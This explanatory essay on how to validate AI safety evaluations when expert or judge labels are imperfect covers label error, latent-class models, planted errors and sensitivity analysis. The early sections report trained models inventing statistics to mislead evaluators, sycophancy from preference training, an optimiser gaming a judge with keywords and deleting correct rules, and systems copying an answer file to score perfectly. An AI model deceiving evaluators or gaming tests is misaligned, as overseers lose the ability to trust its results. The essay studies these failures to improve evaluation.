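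The trained models had become more persuasive when wrong. One supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many of these programs passed. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it improved at the task and misled people much less, so the problem came from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

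The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters and gave evaluators only minutes to decide, so its percentages may not apply to current chatbots or to clinicians. A method that could detect planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance on these models, which suggests developers can't simply rely on existing detectors to catch the problem.

In a related failure, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in the preference data skews the reward and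 then the model's behaviour.

A system can be optimised against a bad label even without training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version with the best score. In one case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but this was counted as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the rules about tax clauses from the instructions. In a one-off test, the wrong label would only have lowered the score by one point, but here it led to the removal of a correct rule that applied to every later contract.

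In another case, the optimiser detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and instructed the system to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. Attempts to improve a judge went wrong in a similar way. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions until its scores matched the reference on 80% of 15 code directories, but they matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Most of the labels in the full set came from another model that Wahi had adjusted to match senior engineers, so the 51.9% is only partly a comparison with people.

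One wrong answer in a key exposed systems that were copying. The key required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract, which no honest analysis would do. Some runs still scored 47 out of 47 because the systems had found a file with the expected answers and copied from it. Without access to the file, the score was 68.1%. Wahi's evidence comes from one practitioner's own projects, with 9 to 100 cases in each test, so it establishes that these failures occur in practice but not how often.

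OpenAI's mental-health work carries some of the same risk. The company uses its detailed guides to desired and undesired replies to train the model and to track its performance. This is a sensible way to make a model follow a policy, and the clinicians' ratings suggest that it helped. But a model trained on a guide will tend to do best on the points the guide covers, so a rising compliance score becomes weaker evidence about harms the guide leaves out.

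### Claims that survive label error

Some conclusions hold even when nobody knows the exact error rates. If a judge does better than guessing and has the same error rates on every system, the measured rate rises with the true rate, so the judge ranks the systems correctly given enough data. A ranking that stays the same under several judges with different weaknesses is more trustworthy than one from a single judge. The small Llama and Qwen models in Han and Takahashi's study fail this check, while the 27-billion-parameter models pass it apart from the result on unanimous labels.

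Large differences are safer to trust than small ones because the raters' errors would have to change a lot to create them. Evaluators can calculate how far sensitivity would have to fall to account for an apparent improvement, then compare that with the falls researchers have observed. The steepest fall in Wen and colleagues' experiment was 44%, from 53% to 30%. With the invented starting rate of 40% and no change in false alarms, sensitivity would have to fall by about 49% to account for OpenAI's 39% reduction, and by about 66% to account for the 52% reduction for suicide and self-harm. The second result is therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of style.

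Evaluators can also give a limit instead of an estimate. False alarms only add to the measured rate, so the true rate can't exceed the measured rate divided by the sensitivity. And since failures can add no more than *p*, the true rate can't be lower than the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate:

measured rate − highest plausible false-alarm rate ≤ *p* ≤ measured rate / lowest plausible sensitivity

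If a judge flags 0.5% of replies and is known to detect at least half of all failures, at most 1% of the replies are failures, however many false alarms it raised. If it flags 12% and raises false alarms on at most 5% of safe replies, at least 7% are failures. Sampling adds some uncertainty to both limits. If a judge flags none of 3,000 replies, its long-run flag rate is probably below 0.1%, so the true failure rate would be below 0.2% if the judge detects at least half of failures, or below 0.5% if it detects only 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* develops a way to estimate failure rates from limits on judges' error rates instead of exact values.

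A lower limit on a system's failure rate is easier to establish than an upper limit. To set the lower limit, people can read the flagged replies and discard the false alarms. To set the upper limit, they need to know the minimum share of failures the judge catches, for the kinds of failure this system produces, including any that training has made harder to notice. They can learn that only by finding failures among the replies the judge passed.

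## Checking a standard when there is no better one

To put a limit on a system's failure rate, evaluators need to know how often their labels are wrong. They could compare the labels with a better standard, but that standard would also need checking, which is the criterion problem again. For many safety labels, the experts' verdict is the best standard there is. The scientists who built early thermometers had the same problem, but their instruments still improved.

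### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang told their story in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning the laws of nature). Scientists can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law that connects height with temperature, but to test that law, they would already have to know the temperature.

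The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Suppose someone marks mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides each scale evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and the water thermometer 26°C. In 1772, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated values. But De Luc had assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. John Dalton later disputed this, and nobody could settle the dispute without a thermometer that both sides trusted.

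In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied features that should make no difference. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. Granados Mateo (2026) points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that these results showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. A thermometer filled with another gas read almost three degrees lower than the air thermometer at about 320°C, and the comparison alone could not show which was right.

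Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when they work in different ways. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into a voltage. All of them gave about −40°C. Pouillet had no proof that any of them worked in such cold, but it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all been wrong by the same amount.

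Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, then use that one to correct the original. NYU's notes include Chang's comparison with a pair of scratched glasses, whose wearer can look through them and still see the scratches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the circularity is not vicious, because each round improves the fit between theory and instruments. The process looks unjustified only if one insists on starting without assumptions.

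Applied to a safety label, the process might go like this:

1. Evaluators accept the clinicians' labels provisionally.
2. They vary things that should not matter, such as the panel, its employer and the order of the replies, and see whether the labels stay the same.
3. They compare the labels with evidence that would go wrong for different reasons, such as interviews with users and records of later emergencies.
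4. Where these disagree, they find out why, change the labelling method and label the replies again.

Suppose the evaluators learn from the interviews that users often came to harm after replies the clinicians had passed, mostly when an earlier conversation contained a warning sign. By comparing the old labels with the interviews, the evaluators would have found a flaw in the labels, and they could try to fix it by showing clinicians the earlier conversations.

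Safety labels are harder to improve than thermometers for two reasons. Physicists could repeat an experiment as often as they liked, while serious harm after a chatbot's reply is rare and has many possible causes. Regnault also relied on the principle that a physical property has only one value in a given situation, but "safe" may have no single value when psychiatrists want different things from a reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers similarly consider poverty too multifaceted for a single scale. Evaluators could label narrower qualities separately, such as whether a reply contains dangerous instructions and whether it directs the user to help, and apply Regnault's test to each.

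### A web of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the laws that connect a trait with other traits and with observable facts. Researchers use the network to predict how a test's scores should behave, and then check those predictions. Alfred Binet's intelligence test first won acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for what had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork. An automated safety test could likewise come to be trusted over clinicians' judgment, but it would first need a record of correct predictions.

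For the label "this reply would harm the user", the predictions might include:

- Clinicians change the label from safe to harmful when a researcher adds dangerous advice to a reply.
- They keep the label when the researcher rewrites the reply in a warmer tone with the same advice.
- Users who received replies labelled harmful do worse afterwards than similar users who received safe ones.

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions of very different kinds than to many similar ones. They see three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the label may not measure harm, the theory of harm may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. A developer who always blames the theory or the study could defend any label, so Cronbach and Meehl require new data to test a revised theory. They would keep a published test out of practical use until someone resolves the conflict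 between prediction and result.

The people who use a label must also agree on what it means. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, they can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a test works. Similarly, psychiatrists with different standards for a good reply will want different evidence that a label measures harm. Developers therefore need to publish their theory of harm along with their labels.

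The psychologist Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has proposed a stricter definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. A label that matched harm only because harmful replies happened to be longer would not be valid. The definition is hard to satisfy, but it suggests the useful experiment of changing how harmful a reply is while keeping everything else the same.

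Few psychologists have done the work that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, concludes that, as a result, the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Evaluators who can't wait for a full network of evidence can use several quicker methods, but each depends on an assumption that its own data cannot test.

### Correcting for known error rates

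The correction for a judge model's mistakes also works for experts or any other reference standard, if an earlier study has measured the standard's sensitivity and specificity. In the anal-cancer screening data that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, 62 of 261 biopsies were positive, or 0.2375. With the biopsy's published sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%, the true prevalence is (0.2375 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.91 − 1), or 22.7%. The total hardly changes because the roughly 15 missed patients nearly offset the 18 false positives. The individual labels are much less reliable, since nearly three in ten positive biopsies would be wrong.

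The correction assumes, without testing it, that the published error rates apply to these patients. Those rates came from an earlier study, which needed its own reference standard. If the biopsy's specificity in these patients were 85%, the corrected prevalence would be 15%, and no one could detect the mistake from the 261 results. The same kind of correction for a new test's sensitivity can produce impossible values when a disease is rare. In one set of simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues at a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was over five trillion, while the true value was 0.8.

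### Inferring error rates from agreement

*Latent-class models* don't require published error rates. They treat each item's true label as unknown (latent) and estimate it together with the raters' error rates. Dawid and Skene published such a method for ratings by several doctors in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for pairs of diagnostic tests in 1980.

The models work because more raters or more groups of patients provide more equations. Botella and colleagues point out that two raters and one group give only three independent counts for five unknowns. Hui and Walter added a second group with a different prevalence, which adds three counts but only one unknown, so there are six of each. Adding a third rater instead also works, because three raters can give eight patterns of yes and no, which provide seven independent counts for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and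 three specificities.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal each rater's accuracy. Suppose three clinicians err independently, and each errs equally often on harmful and harmless replies. If clinician A's error rate is *a* and clinician B's is *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*)

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
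| A and B | 86% | 0.72 |
| A and C | 77% | 0.54 |
| B and C | 74% | 0.48 |

We can find A's error rate by multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't. The terms for B and C cancel out, leaving (1 − 2*a*)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. So 1 − 2*a* is 0.9, and A is wrong 5% of the time. The same steps give error rates of 10% for B and 20% for C, without anyone knowing the right label for any reply.

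With more complicated data, Dawid and Skene's method starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates against those labels, updates the labels by giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. This resembles Chang's iteration, but every round uses the same votes, so it can't correct a mistake the raters share.

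Suppose A and B trained together and always give the same label, which is wrong 20% of the time. C is wrong only 5% of the time, independently of A and B, and half of the replies are harmful. C then agrees with each of them on 77% of replies. The same calculation now gives A and B an error rate of zero and C an error rate of 23%. The method would discount the objections of C, the most accurate clinician, and checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem because the model would fit the data perfectly.

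Some statistical models allow for shared errors, but they require an assumption about how raters share them. A 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cites research in which models with different assumptions all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Hui and Walter's method also assumes that raters are equally accurate in both groups. This could easily be false if one group consists of ordinary chats and the other of chats with a crisis service, where users may state the danger more openly. The method uses all six counts to estimate six unknowns, so there are no data left to test this assumption.

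### Combining several imperfect tests

A *composite reference standard* combines the results of several tests under a fixed rule. The test under evaluation has to stay out of the combination to avoid incorporation bias. Take an invented set of 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. Clinicians read the transcripts, and a separate team interviews the users. Each method has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent:

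| Label a reply harmful if | Harmful replies found | Harmless replies wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The clinicians object | 80 | 495 |
| Either method finds harm | 96 | 965 |
| Both methods find harm | 64 | 25 |

The "either" rule suits a developer who wants a list of replies for further review, while the "both" rule produces a smaller set of harmful examples with a much lower share of errors. The numbers assume that the two methods make errors independently, so a second panel reading the same transcripts would add much less than the interviews. The choice of rule also partly defines what counts as harm. The "either" rule includes anything that worries the clinicians or emerges in the interviews, and no calculation can show that this is the right definition.

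*Discrepancy analysis* is a cheaper method in which researchers compare a new test with an imperfect standard and use a third test only where the two disagree. In a 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise against it because mistakes shared by the test and the standard go unchecked, which biases the results. Some researchers now also run the third test on a sample of the agreements, but it is unclear how much of the bias this removes.

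### Asking maintainers about patches already accepted

Evaluators can also test the experts by giving them items with a known history. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in a study published in March 2026. The study examined whether AI-written patches (changes to a program's code) that pass the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark would satisfy the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code, without saying which they were.

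The maintainers accepted only 68% of the merged patches, so their decisions are a noisy standard. Agreement was still higher than at NeurIPS, where a second committee upheld about half of the first one's acceptances. Many of the maintainers' objections must have been minor, because they rated about 85% of the merged patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

METR allowed for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got a score of 50%. Before this adjustment, the models scored on average 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. After it, the average gap was 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

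Dividing by 0.68 is the algebraic correction with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%, which means it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. METR could not check this assumption because it had no set of patches known to be bad. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the model's patches are good, rather than 50%, since (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41.

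The scaling also assumes that maintainers accept good AI patches as often as they accept the merged human ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some merged patches. If this made them more lenient, 68% is too high a baseline for the AI patches, and the models' scaled scores are too low. But if some of the human patches should never have been merged, the maintainers were right to reject them, and the scaled scores are too high.

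The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 merged patches. It could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could give a score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many unfair tests among the hardest tasks, so the assumption probably makes the maintainers' scores somewhat too low.

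The comparison with human developers is unequal because they usually revise a patch after feedback, while the models had a single attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The design is still useful, and adding a set of patches with known faults would fill its main gap.

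### Planting known errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (November 2026) planted errors in scientific papers to test AI systems that review them. They had an AI model insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors included wrong signs in equations, numbers that did not add up, misreported citations and contradictions between sections. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The systems reviewed three altered copies of each paper, with at most four errors per copy, and one unaltered copy to check for false alarms.

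Because the researchers knew where the errors were, they could measure each reviewer's sensitivity without asking an expert whether the paper was sound. They tested twelve AI reviewers. Skepthical, their own system, found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%. Two small models that other teams had trained on past reviews found under 3% in both fields. No human reviewers were tested, but the same design would work for them.

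The answer key does not remove expert judgment entirely. Three AI judges decided whether a review had identified each planted error, and the researchers compared the judges with a human on only one paper. The unaltered copies are real papers that may contain errors of their own, so a criticism of one is not necessarily a false alarm. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether mathematical criticisms were false alarms. This is a form of incorporation bias, because the module helped to grade the system it belongs to.

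Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Models that researchers train to deceive have the same problem. A number changed in one place will often contradict the rest of the paper, but an author's misunderstanding may run through the whole paper and contradict nothing, which would make it harder to notice.

The mix of severities also matters, because most of the reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of blatantly harmful replies, 70% of clearly harmful ones and 35% of subtly harmful ones. If a test contains equal numbers of each, their sensitivity is 65%. But if 80% of the harmful replies in real use are subtle, 15% clear and 5% blatant, their sensitivity in real use is 43%. If they flagged 4% of real replies, with no false alarms, a developer who corrected for the test sensitivity would report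 a harm rate of 6.2% when the true rate was 9.3%.

Planted replies could still greatly improve safety evaluations, which often have no direct estimate of how much the experts miss. Researchers could remove the crisis line from a good reply or add a dangerous detail, then slip the altered reply into the clinicians' normal work. A clinician who misses a blatant planted danger has clearly made a mistake. Researchers could also change only the tone of other replies to see whether style alone affects the verdict. Borsboom's definition suggests both experiments.

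### How much error would reverse the conclusion

When evaluators can't determine the experts' error rates, they can still test how much their conclusion depends on them. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, and it applies to every uncertain assumption, not only to a test's sensitivity. Evaluators state the conclusion as a threshold, choose a plausible range for each error rate, recalculate the result across those ranges, and find the point at which the conclusion would reverse.

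Suppose a developer claims that at most 5% of a chatbot's replies to users at risk are harmful, and clinicians object to 4% of a very large sample. The table gives the corrected harm rate for different error rates:

| Clinicians' sensitivity | Specificity 100% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

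The developer should report a harm rate of 2.3% to 6.7%, not 4%. If the clinicians never object to a harmless reply, the claim fails once they miss more than 20% of the harmful ones. If they object to 1% of harmless replies, it fails once they miss more than about 39%. Readers can then judge the claim using their own view of how accurate the clinicians are.

METR's study holds up well under this kind of analysis. Its two average gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the automated tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of good AI patches, far below the 68% of merged human patches they accepted. If they also accepted some bad patches, the gap would be wider. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the tests overstate how many patches maintainers would accept, but not by how much. Uncertainty about the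 68% alone puts the gap anywhere between 15 and 29 points.

Evaluators can report validity as a range too. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they exclude from their definition of creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, they tentatively infer that at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity. That share is then between 36% and 84%, a range that further studies could narrow.

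A sensitivity analysis is weakest in its choice of ranges, because a developer can make almost any claim look secure by assuming that the experts rarely err. Each limit of a range therefore needs its own evidence. A developer who rules out a clinician sensitivity below 80% should be able to show that clinicians caught at least that share of planted replies, including the subtle ones.
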